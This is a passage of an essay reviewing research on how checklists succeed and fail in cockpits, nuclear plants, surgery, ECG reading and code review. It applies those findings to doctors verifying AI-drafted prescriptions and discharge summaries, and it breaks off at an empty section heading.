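Cockpit checklists spread after a crash on 30 October 1935. A prototype Boeing bomber, the Model 299, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, pitched up, stalled at about 300 feet, crashed and burned. Two of the five men on board died. *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reports that investigators blamed a lock on the elevator, the surface that tips an aircraft's nose up or down. Earlier aircraft had wooden locks with red streamers, but the Model 299's locks were internal and the pilots had to release them. In the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, the surviving pilot recalls that neither pilot had released them.

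The pilot who died was an experienced test pilot flying this type of aircraft for the first time. The Army Air Corps concluded that the weak point was human memory and wrote checklists for use at takeoff, in flight, before landing and after landing. The idea spread slowly, and in 1937 Britain's Royal Air Force still expected pilots to memorise their checks. Schultz (2012), in *Where did checklists come from?*, compares the Air Corps lists to recipes, with written steps that crews carried out in order. Airline pilots now mostly use their checklists differently.

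### Reading to act and reading to verify

Degani and Wiener's *Cockpit Checklists* describes two ways to use a checklist. With a do-list, a pilot reads a step, carries it out and reads the next. With challenge and response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One then reads out each item, such as "flaps", and the other looks at the control and states its setting.

Challenge and response gives the crew a second chance to notice a forgotten step. In an invented example, a pilot forgets one step in 100 during set-up, and the crew catches 95% of the forgotten steps when reading the list, so one step in 2,000 stays undone. With a do-list, nobody sets up the aircraft beforehand, so a pilot who skips one line in 100 leaves one step in 100 undone. But the advantage of challenge and response depends on the crew actually looking again. If they catch only half of the forgotten steps, one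 step in 200 stays undone.

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at a US airline on 72 flights, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. They saw many ways that crews went through a checklist without properly rechecking the items, though they did not count errors. At night, some pilots took out the checklist card but left the light off. Others touched the card without taking it from its slot, then recited the items. Some read several items at once and got the answers all together. The pilot flying often gave the correct reply immediately without looking, especially on the approach to landing. Several pilots trusted these readings so little that they went through their own list from memory just before takeoff.

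A crew member can therefore give the right reply without doing the check. In 1988, the crew of Delta Flight 1141 tried to take off from Dallas without extending the flaps, and crashed. The cockpit recording shows that they had read the checklist. When the second officer said "flaps", the first officer gave the right answer, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", less than a second later. Investigators noted that this left little time to look at anything. The crew in the Detroit crash a year earlier had skipped the checklist that included the flaps, and their aircraft also left the ground without them extended.

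### Deviations on 60 flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, provide the counts that the earlier study lacked. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights, nearly all with two large airlines, and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. There were 899, or 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring, such as a late or missing call, 314 were in the procedures for operating the aircraft, and 194 were in the use of checklists:

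| Checklist deviation | Times seen | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Used the list as a do-list without setting up first | 48 | Steps that are not on the list get left out |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 | A captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off |
| Left out, shortened or misworded an item | 42 | Some crews put an item off and then forgot it |
| Started the list at a bad moment | 31 | A captain called for the taxi list when nearing a runway intersection |
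| Recited the list from memory | 17 | The pilot did not read the card |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | In 10 cases the other pilot suggested it |

Pilots still did most checks properly. One airline's checklists had 197 items, so 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be fewer than two per 100 items. Thirty-one flights had two or fewer deviations, and the other 29 had between 3 and 13. Crews with more checklist deviations before takeoff tended to have more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests some crews had looser habits.

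Only 18% of the 899 deviations were corrected, but this is a poor measure of how many errors checklists catch, because many of the deviations were trivial and a few were sensible. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence. The 62 cases where pilots set up equipment wrongly are more informative. Of these, 32 were corrected, and the other 30 got past both pilots and any checklist that covered the item.

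The second pilot usually did not correct the flying pilot's deviations. Captains corrected 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12% of those that captains made. First officers may have noticed less or found it awkward to challenge a superior. The counts are approximate, because Berman was the only observer and judged whether pilots had looked at a control by the direction of their heads. Crews also knew they were being studied, and may be less careful on other days.

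Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots' checking habits weaken because careless checks bring no feedback. A control is nearly always in the right position, so a careless glance usually gives the same result as a proper look. A pilot may also mistake a memory of setting a switch on an earlier flight for one from the current flight, or look straight at a wrong setting and see the usual one. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes an imaginary captain who hears "Pressurization?", glances at the wrong control, the selector for landing altitude, and replies "Set".

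Something similar may have happened on a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in August 2005. The Boeing 737 took off with its pressurisation on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it that way. The pilots missed the setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They then misread the cabin altitude warning and passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

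### A check that one crew almost never made

Before takeoff, pilots must move the flight controls fully in each direction, which would reveal a lock like the one on the Model 299. In May 2014, the pilots of a Gulfstream business jet in Bedford, Massachusetts, left the lock on and skipped the check, and the jet ran off the end of the runway, killing all seven people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* reports that the same pilots had failed to complete the check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

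The investigators asked a trade body, the National Business Aviation Association, to find out how common this was. Its *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analysed recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.6% of flights and none of it on 2.0%. This is unusually good evidence because the recorders measured how far the controls moved, whereas ticks or spoken replies would have shown only that crews said they had done the check.

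News of the crash had little lasting effect. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.8% before the accident and 1.5% after the preliminary findings came out, but had risen again to about 2% by the end of 2015. The share with a missing or partial check averaged 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it.

The rate across business aviation may well be higher, since only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those operators are probably more careful than most. But a check counted as partial if even one control stopped short, so a partial check could be nearly complete. An NTSB safety alert mentions four accidents in two years in which pilots tried to fly with the control locks on. It links such omissions to interruptions, time pressure and complacency, among other causes.

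### Emergency lists for the wrong emergency

Crews rarely use an emergency checklist on a real flight, and *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) adds that pilots know how much it matters. Emergency checklists are therefore less likely to suffer from careless habits, but they can fail in other ways. *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian) draws on simulator sessions, checklists from over 30 manufacturers and airlines, and interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents.

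Crews can carry out every item on a checklist faithfully and still address the wrong problem, because they misread the signs and chose the wrong list. For example, when an engine stops, its oil pressure drops and triggers a low-oil-pressure alert. In simulators, crews often work through the list for low oil pressure when they need the one for a lost engine.

Sometimes the right list is missing, hard to find or too long. In 1980, the crew of a Saudi Arabian airliner spent several minutes looking in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook for the cargo-fire list, which was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. In 1998, the smoke and fire lists on Swissair Flight 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an odd smell.

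A confusing list can also lead people to miss steps. Burian, in *Emergency and Abnormal Checklist Design Factors Influencing Flight Crew Response*, analyses a 1996 fire on a DC-10 cargo aircraft. The first checklist had one branch for crews who needed to descend and another for those who did not. The flight engineer took the second branch, apparently without asking the captain. Burian suggests that the engineer may have chosen it because the aircraft was not descending at the time, although the checklist was asking whether it needed to.

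On the next list, the engineer missed two steps and did not finish a third. One of the missed steps, pulling a handle to shut off cabin air, was in the middle of four places that gave much the same instruction about cabin pressure. The aircraft was still partly pressurised when it landed, which delayed the evacuation, and the five people on board barely escaped. Burian doesn't blame the engineer for using the list like a cookbook, since designers may want crews to do that when there is little time to think.

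### Nuclear procedures and the gaps in them

The nuclear industry had to deal with the problem of the wrong list after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its emergency procedures were event-based, so operators had to decide what had gone wrong, such as a broken steam pipe, before they could choose a procedure. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but a control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, and a gauge suggested that there was too much water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

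Plants then adopted symptom-based procedures. Operators start from readings such as temperature, pressure and water level, and act to keep the core cool even if they don't yet know what has broken. They no longer have to begin with the dangerous step of identifying the accident. Plants also kept procedures for particular faults, which operators reach by following branching instructions.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, asked whether operators could simply follow the steps in their emergency procedures. They filmed crews from two plants in 38 training-simulator runs of emergencies that the procedures did not fully fit. In one type of emergency, reactor water leaked into a neighbouring cooling system. One plant's procedure included a step to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how.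 The other plant had a suitable procedure, but the branches in its procedures did not always lead crews to it. In the second type, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat while a relief valve was also leaking. In one version of this emergency, crews who had restored the water supply had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the supply off again.

Most crews coped by tracing leaks with diagrams and alarm printouts, and by recognising that they should not follow the steps that would have undone their work. But in each scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10%, struggled to find the source of the problem. Two crews also misjudged the signs of the leaking valve, at first taking them for ordinary cooling and deciding against starting a safety system. In another scenario, most crews did not realise that they were free to start that system early, and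 waited until they reached a more explicit instruction.

Roth and colleagues chose emergencies that the procedures did not fit, so the experiment can't show how common such gaps are. They offer three interpretations of the results. The first is that plants could write better procedures. The second is that plants could accept that the procedures are there to protect the core and need not be the best response to every fault, in which case crews who followed them exactly would have been safe in the end. Roth and colleagues favour the third, that no set of procedures can cover everything and that plants should help operators diagnose problems themselves. They acknowledge that their results alone do not show which interpretation is right.

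On-screen procedures may help operators follow the steps. In *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II* (1995), Converse had eight pairs of licensed operators run a simulated reactor with procedures on paper and on a screen. In accident scenarios, they made half as many errors with the screen but were slower to start a procedure. In normal operation, the screen made no difference to errors. The study was small and compared a screen with paper, so it can't show whether operators would keep checking carefully after years of using either.

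### When the surgical checklist became compulsory

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team reads them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared three months before and three months after hospitals across the province each introduced a checklist. Ontario's government had made hospitals report publicly on their use of one.

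| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the earlier one. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to a halving.

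Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that the most likely explanation was that staff had not really used the list. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but Urbach and colleagues did not watch any operations to verify this. Haynes and colleagues measured whether staff carried out six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Even in this successful trial, then, staff missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

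The gap between the studies has other possible causes. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements, or the attention that comes with being in a trial, could account for some of the fall in deaths. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Ontario's surgical teams may already have been doing most of the checks, and its hospital records probably missed many complications. Leape's explanation fits the evidence from cockpits, but the two studies can't show how much of the missing benefit was due to people ticking off checks they hadn't done.

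### Whether following a procedure takes judgement

Dekker (2003) argues in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that managers who respond to skipped checks with stricter rules misunderstand procedures. Nobody can write a step that allows for every situation, so the person using it has to decide whether, when and how it applies. In his view, safety depends on how skilfully people make those decisions. They can fail by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, or by departing from one that does. His example of the first failure is Swissair 111, whose crew worked through their checklists as the fire spread. The example is imperfect, because Canada's investigators calculated that the crew probably could not have landed safely even if they had started descending immediately.

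Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, find two models in the research on safety rules. In the first, experts write the rules in advance and managers treat any departure as a violation to eliminate. In the second, rules are local and changeable, and competence includes adapting them to circumstances. Hale and Borys want organisations to draw on both, and to keep revising their rules with the people who use them.

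Defenders of strict procedure reply that most failures involve no such judgement, because someone just left out a step. The Gulfstream pilots had no reason to think the control check did not apply to them. Burian describes a Boeing 727 flight engineer who, in 1996, dealt with an air-conditioning fault without consulting the checklist and opened a valve the list said to close. The aircraft rapidly lost pressure, and the engineer, the captain and a flight attendant briefly lost consciousness.

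The accident record only partly supports this reply. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. That is a lot for one kind of lapse, but far from most of the accidents. Because the count covers only accidents, it also leaves out flights on which the crew used a checklist to catch a forgotten task in time.

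Much of the disagreement depends on how often the procedure fits the case. In an invented example, experts use a list 1,000 times and it doesn't suit 10 of the cases. They recognise nine of those 10, about the success rate of Roth's crews, but also leave out a step for no good reason in 2% of the other cases. That makes nine useful departures and about 20 careless ones. If the list didn't suit 100 of the cases, they would make 90 useful departures and 18 careless ones. At the rate of nearly 18% that NBAA found, careless departures would outnumber useful ones either way. Most careless departures do no harm, so the balance also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. But it makes sense to be strict about a short routine check that nearly always applies, and to leave more to judgement in an unusual emergency.

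### Lists that an AI writes for each case

People who use AI checklists probably also lose the habit of checking. If one draft in 30 has a wrong dose, a doctor who ticks the kidney item without opening the blood test will usually get away with it, as the Gulfstream pilots did. Doctors may get even less feedback than pilots, because a patient who takes too much metformin may go to another hospital days later.

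A checklist that an AI writes for one message is harder to recite from memory than a cockpit checklist, so doctors would at least have to read it. The changing wording might also hold their attention longer. But lists for repeat prescriptions would soon look much alike, with items for the dose, the kidneys and allergies. Researchers would have to follow doctors for months to find out whether the variety makes a lasting difference.

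Only some of the protection that pilots get from challenge and response carries over to a doctor checking an AI draft against a list. A pilot who checks the flaps has usually just helped to set up the aircraft and knows what the setting should be. The doctor has not worked out a dose, and no colleague is listening to the answers. Writing the reply first, before going through the list, would be closer to cockpit practice. The missing colleague may matter too. When Roth's crews replaced an implausible explanation with a better one, a different crew member proposed the better one. An AI that writes both the draft and the checklist is a poor substitute for that colleague, because the same misunderstanding can shape both.

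That also makes the wrong-list problem harder to notice. Pilots know they have chosen the list for low oil pressure and can reconsider. If an AI mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, it may write a sensible checklist for a stomach bug, and the doctor may not realise that the AI has already made a diagnosis. A hospital could borrow the nuclear industry's answer and add a few fixed checks on the patient's condition, such as breathing, alertness and blood sugar, that doctors make whatever the AI's diagnosis.

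Airlines can also test and correct a fixed list before crews depend on it. Burian recommends that several ordinary pilots who did not help write a list test it, first at a table and then in a simulator. Nobody can do that with a list an AI writes on the spot. A hospital could test a large sample of the AI's lists, but some lists as muddled as the DC-10's would still reach doctors.

Hospitals could, however, measure whether doctors do the checks. Record systems can log whether a doctor opened the blood test before sending the reply, much as flight recorders showed whether pilots had moved the controls. A doctor could still open a result without reading it, and because every message would have a new list, someone would have to match each item to the right part of the record. Even so, doctors would find it much harder to satisfy the log out of habit than to tick a box.

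## What makes a list of checks work

A specific checklist item, such as "compare the pump's rate with the order", names the things to compare. A generic item, such as "make sure the dose is appropriate", would fit almost any case, and a doctor could tick it after rereading only the draft. Specific items also let a hospital log whether the check was done. If an item tells the doctor to open last week's blood test, the hospital can log whether the doctor opened it, but "make sure the dose is appropriate" corresponds to no page in the record. Much of the disagreement about checklists may come from using the word "checklist" for lists of both kinds.

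In most of the experiments that separate the two, clinicians checked their own work or a colleague's. These experiments didn't involve AI, so they are indirect evidence about checking an AI's draft.

### Four kinds of error at the infusion pump

Researchers at a Canadian hospital compared two checklists in a simulated chemotherapy unit, where actors playing patients and a colleague kept interrupting the nurses. Ten nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps that the colleague had set up, half with the unit's existing checklist and half with a revised one. The table shows how many of the planted errors they caught.

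| Error | What the revised list had for it | Existing list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | Specific items, now in the order of the pump's screens | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong patient | A new item: compare the name and number on the armband with the drug label | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Label doesn't match the order | The same loose instruction to check one against the other | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
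| Unsuitable treatment | A new reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The armband item made a very large difference. The old form had an instruction to check the armband, but it was at the top of the page and nurses did not routinely follow it. The revised form made the instruction a checklist item and named the details to compare, so its position may have mattered as much as its wording.

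The reminder to stop and think didn't help anyone catch an error. However, spotting an unsuitable treatment takes knowledge of chemotherapy protocols, and neither list had a specific item for that error, so the experiment can't show whether an item like "compare the dose with the protocol's maximum" would have worked better. The experiment compared lists with and without a specific item only for wrong-patient errors.

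The published totals also don't match the counts for the four kinds of error. The researchers report that nurses caught 49 of 130 errors with the existing list and 71 with the revised one, but the four counts add up to 63 and 76. By those counts, the overall gain was 10 percentage points instead of 17, and the armband item accounts for all of that gain.

### Rechecking an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and a difficult one may show several abnormalities. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) asked 15 cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years of ECG experience to interpret 12 difficult ECGs and then check their interpretations. The fellows checked six by looking again and the other six with a list of five items, such as calculating the heart rate and scanning the whole strip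 to confirm the rhythm. Missed diagnoses and wrong extra diagnoses both counted as errors, so fellows could not improve their scores just by reporting more problems.

The fellows removed a net 3 of their 148 errors when they checked without the list, and 26 of 134 when they checked with it. Checking without the list improved eight interpretations and made seven worse, while checking with it improved 19 and made four worse. But everyone did the check without the list first, and they spent longer on the check with it (63 seconds per ECG, compared with 35).

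A later experiment randomized the order. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), 16 cardiology residents checked their readings of 12 ECGs, half with a similar list and half with only an instruction to check their interpretation. They had made about 1.5 errors per ECG, and corrected 0.27 of them with the list and 0.04 without. An eye tracker showed that with the list, their eyes stopped in 88 places on average instead of 52, and they looked at more of the 12 views of the heart. They also took 11 seconds longer, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra time alone might explain the benefit.

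The same team had used a patient simulator to test a checklist for heart examinations. Doctors corrected some of their diagnoses when they could re-examine the simulator while going through the list, and accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research. Going through the list with only their memory of the examination did not help. If the same holds for AI drafts, a checklist item that a doctor can answer from the draft alone is unlikely to help much.

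In the largest of these ECG trials, though, neither a specific list nor a generic list about avoiding biased thinking led to significantly better diagnoses. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 61 doctors to one of the two lists or to no list. The doctors read 20 ECGs, half of them designed to mislead.

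One possible reason is that these doctors used the lists during their first reading, not to check it afterwards, but the 2013 experiment doesn't fit that explanation very well. Its fellows also read six new ECGs with the list from the start, and the published totals imply about 1.1 errors per ECG, compared with 1.6 when they read the first 12 without it. This comparison is weak too, because the six ECGs were different and came last. The conflict between the trials remains unexplained, and the 2019 trial deserves at least as much weight as the earlier ones because it randomly assigned people to separate groups.

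### What novices and experts need from an item

In *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014), 44 people with different amounts of experience used a six-item list to check their readings of ten ECGs.

| | Errors at first, per person | Errors fixed with the list | Time spent on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (16) | 32.4 | 2.6 (8%) | 80 seconds |
| Intermediates (20) | 30.5 | 1.6 (5%) | 57 seconds |
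| Experts (8) | 16.5 | 0.5 (3%) | 20 seconds |

According to the abstract, novices "disproportionately benefited", but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The figure for experts is especially uncertain because its standard error is twice as large as the gain. The 15 fellows in the 2013 experiment had as much experience as those experts and removed 19% of their errors. Nobody in the 2014 study checked their readings without a list, so some of the corrections might have happened without one. AHRQ notes that some studies found checklists more useful to novices and in complex cases, but calls the evidence on complexity inconclusive.

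Asking what each group lacks seems more useful. Experts mostly know what an abnormal ECG looks like but may overlook part of it, so a reminder such as "check the intervals" can be enough. Novices may look at the right interval and not know that it is too long. The children's ECG checklist in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* supplies that knowledge. One item gives a 100-millisecond limit for a particular part of the heartbeat and lists the conditions that a longer one may indicate. Recchia's lay participants needed the same help, because their lists did not include what a result would mean for the answer.

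### Lists of possible diagnoses

A list can also supply the possible conclusions. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath, and the students could order any of 30 tests for each patient. A control group only gave a diagnosis. A second group had a generic prompt to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The rest had the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, with a warning that the right one might be missing. The list included the right diagnosis for three of the six patients.

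| Help | Right diagnosis | Average confidence, from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 |

The prompt made no significant difference. Students who had it wrote down about four diagnoses per patient, roughly the number that people in earlier studies considered without a prompt. The list helped a great deal when it contained the answer, apparently by giving students the right idea. These students ordered about as many tests as the control group, and the tests were no more relevant.

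When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, students did slightly worse than the control group, as critics of checklists would expect, but the difference could be due to chance. The list raised students' confidence whether or not it included the right diagnosis, by nine points when it didn't.

These averages suggest how complete a list needs to be. If it contains the right diagnosis for a share s of patients, students will be right in

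0.75s + 0.43(1 − s)

of cases. This exceeds the control group's 0.49 once s is above about 19%, so even a list with many gaps could be worth having. An AI's list might do worse than the formula implies, because the diagnoses it leaves out are likely to be unusual ones that a doctor would also miss. Students also gain more from a list of common causes than experienced doctors would. When Ely and Graber gave a list of diagnoses to primary care doctors in ordinary practice, AHRQ reports, it made no significant difference.

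In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, the prompt "Consider other explanations" leaves the doctor to think of that diagnosis. A list of causes of vomiting in a child with diabetes would include it, and the doctor could then check the blood sugar.

### How far the medical trials favour specific lists

Several other trials also suggest that task-specific lists help more than generic ones. AHRQ cites one in which a list of diagnoses improved medical students' accuracy, mainly in difficult cases, but a generic list about bias did not. In another, a specific list for chest X-rays raised the share of abnormalities that students detected from 42% to 50%. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW, a generic aid meant to slow doctors' reasoning and counter particular biases, but it did not significantly reduce their errors. PSNet's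 *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (2022) summarises a review of 25 diagnostic checklists, in which those focused on the task itself were associated with fewer errors.

The broadest analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), does not confirm the pattern. It combined 29 experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. After excluding three experiments that had trained people with the tool beforehand, it found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), which means an average person with such a tool would score higher than about 58% of people without one. It found no factor that made the improvement larger.

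The analysis included so few trials of each kind of tool that it could easily have missed a real difference between specific and generic lists. But any claim that specific lists are far better has to rely on individual experiments, most of them small. The evidence is strongest for single items aimed at a known error, such as the armband check.

### Reading software documents and code

Another way to make a list specific, which software engineers have tested, is to give each reader only one kind of fault to find. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had graduate students look for faults in requirements, the documents that describe what a program should do. Some read without guidance ("ad hoc"), some used a general checklist, and some followed a scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. Teammates followed different scenarios.

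Students with the general checklist did no better than those without guidance. According to Porter's summary on a University of Maryland page, students with scenarios found more of the faults that their scenarios covered and were no worse at finding other faults. This is evidence against the worry that a narrow list makes people miss what it leaves out, at least when they have plenty of time to read the document. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* and again found that scenarios helped and the checklist did not.

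Porter's summary describes the replications by other groups as consistent with the original. But *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), which used the original team's materials in Italy, found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. The general checklist's poor performance is therefore better established than the scenarios' success.

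Too much structure can also make a checklist less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) asked 70 people, most with little experience of code review, to find errors in simple and complex code using a plain checklist, a step-by-step guided one, or no list. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports that the guided list helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code, but that in complex code people did better with the plain list, which let them choose how to proceed. This pattern is tentative because the study found no strong overall relationship between the kind of guidance and performance.

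Sometimes telling people what kind of error to look for is enough. In an online experiment, 150 people, most of them with at least three years' experience as developers, reviewed code that contained a security flaw. Reviewers asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the code and its flaws, brought no significant further gain. A hospital might likewise get some of the benefit of a list by telling doctors that AI drafts tend to get doses wrong, which is more specific than the nurses' reminder to stop and think.

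### Lists that a language model writes

A language model can write a new, specific list for every case, which no hospital committee could do. But in Recchia's experiment, experts thought that only 39% of the items listed beside GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to help.

In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn each instruction to an AI into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Human judges then scored responses to the instruction with or without the checklist. Agreement between judges rose from 0.194 without the checklist to 0.256 with it, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is a small improvement from a low base, and it doesn't show that the judges found more errors.

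Most other tests have given the list to a model instead of a person, which makes them even weaker evidence. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings. In some of its examples with three small, now old models, a checklist brought the scores of Gemma-2-27B and a Mistral model closer to the human ratings but moved those of Qwen2.5-7B further away.

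A checklist item can be specific and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In one example, the task was to name the programming language of a short piece of code, which was C. One item on the AI-written list was whether the response correctly identified the "printf" function as characteristic of C. A response of just "C" would be right but would fail that item.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

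Researchers often measure agreement because it doesn't require them to know the right answer. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a problem.

Suppose two doctors each review the same 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries, 20 of which contain a serious error. They first flag whatever worries them, without a list. They then review a similar set using a list of checks, most of which are for the right headings and a follow-up date. Few of the serious errors affect the headings or the date.

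| | No list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries each doctor flags, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Sound summaries each doctor flags, of 80 | 8 | 16 |
| Summaries on which the doctors agree, of 100 | 76 | 96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Right decisions per doctor, of 100 | 84 | 68 |
| Faulty summaries that at least one doctor flags | 17 | 4 |

With the list, the doctors agree almost perfectly because they look at the same irrelevant things, and each catches a third as many errors as before. The second doctor also no longer catches any errors the first one missed. Without the list, they notice different problems and together catch 17 of the 20 errors.

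Low agreement between two doctors is more informative about their accuracy than high agreement. When they disagree about whether a summary is faulty, one of them must be wrong, so if they agree on only 76 summaries out of 100, their average accuracy can't be above 88%. High agreement doesn't set a minimum accuracy, because both doctors can be wrong about the same summaries.

Automated judges can agree because their methods are similar. *Check-Eval* (2024) describes a method in which a language model scores texts with a checklist. On pairs of Portuguese legal texts, the method's scores matched automated labels more closely than human ones. The paper suggests that the automated labels were closer to the method's systematic approach. That may be true, but it doesn't show which labels were more accurate.

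Disagreement can still help improve a list. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared a person's answers with those of several language models on a checklist for judging the quality of published studies. The researchers then revised items based on the disagreements. If careful readers answer the same item differently, its wording may well be unclear. A hospital could test an AI's lists this way before using them, but it would need summaries with known errors to find out whether the clearer items helped readers catch errors.

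### One discharge summary, two lists

In another invented case, a 78-year-old woman is going home after treatment for pneumonia. The doctors stopped ramipril, her blood pressure drug, on the second day because her kidney function had worsened. A chest scan showed a small lump in one lung, and the radiologist recommended another scan in three months. The AI's draft discharge summary lists ramipril among the medicines to continue and doesn't mention the lump.

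An AI asked for a checklist might produce either of these:

| Part of the summary | Poor item | Good item |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Are the medicines correct? | Open today's medicine chart. Does every drug and dose in the draft match it? Does the draft explain any drug from before admission that is no longer on the chart? |
| Follow-up | Is the follow-up plan suitable? | Open every scan report from this stay. Does the draft include each follow-up that the radiologist recommended, with a date? |
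| Test results | Is anything missing? | Open the list of tests still awaiting results. Does the draft name the person who will look at each one? |

A doctor could tick every item on the poor list without looking beyond the draft. Ramipril would look correct because the patient has taken it for years and the dose is normal, so the doctor would miss that error and probably the missing scan too. To complete the good list, the doctor has to check the chart, where ramipril is absent, and the radiologist's report. Each item on the good list names two things to compare, as the armband item did, and shows what counts as a failure.

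The good list also starts from the record, so it covers the lump, which the draft omits. "Open every scan report" is safer than "open the chest scan of 3 March" because an AI that overlooked that scan when drafting the summary could overlook it again when writing the list. These items would suit nearly every discharge, so a hospital could write and test them once and use the AI only to link each one to the right pages.

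A bad decision that the AI copied correctly would still pass the good list. Suppose the ward has prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for five more days, and the patient's usual simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, is still on the chart. Together they can cause severe muscle damage. The draft lists both drugs at the doses on the chart, so it passes the medicines item. The hospital could add an item for drug interactions, but it can't foresee every bad decision, and the nurses reminded to ask whether the order made sense caught none of the 30 unsuitable treatments. The researchers in that experiment suggest separating such judgements from the routine comparisons. Here, a pharmacist could review the treatment while the doctor compares the draft with the record.

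## Time, rare errors and good answers rejected

The good discharge list takes up a doctor's time for every patient, including the many whose summaries contain no errors. After weeks of finding nothing, the doctor may search less carefully. The list may also lead the doctor to reject a correct summary. It is worth using only if the extra errors it catches outweigh these drawbacks.

### The price of highlighting

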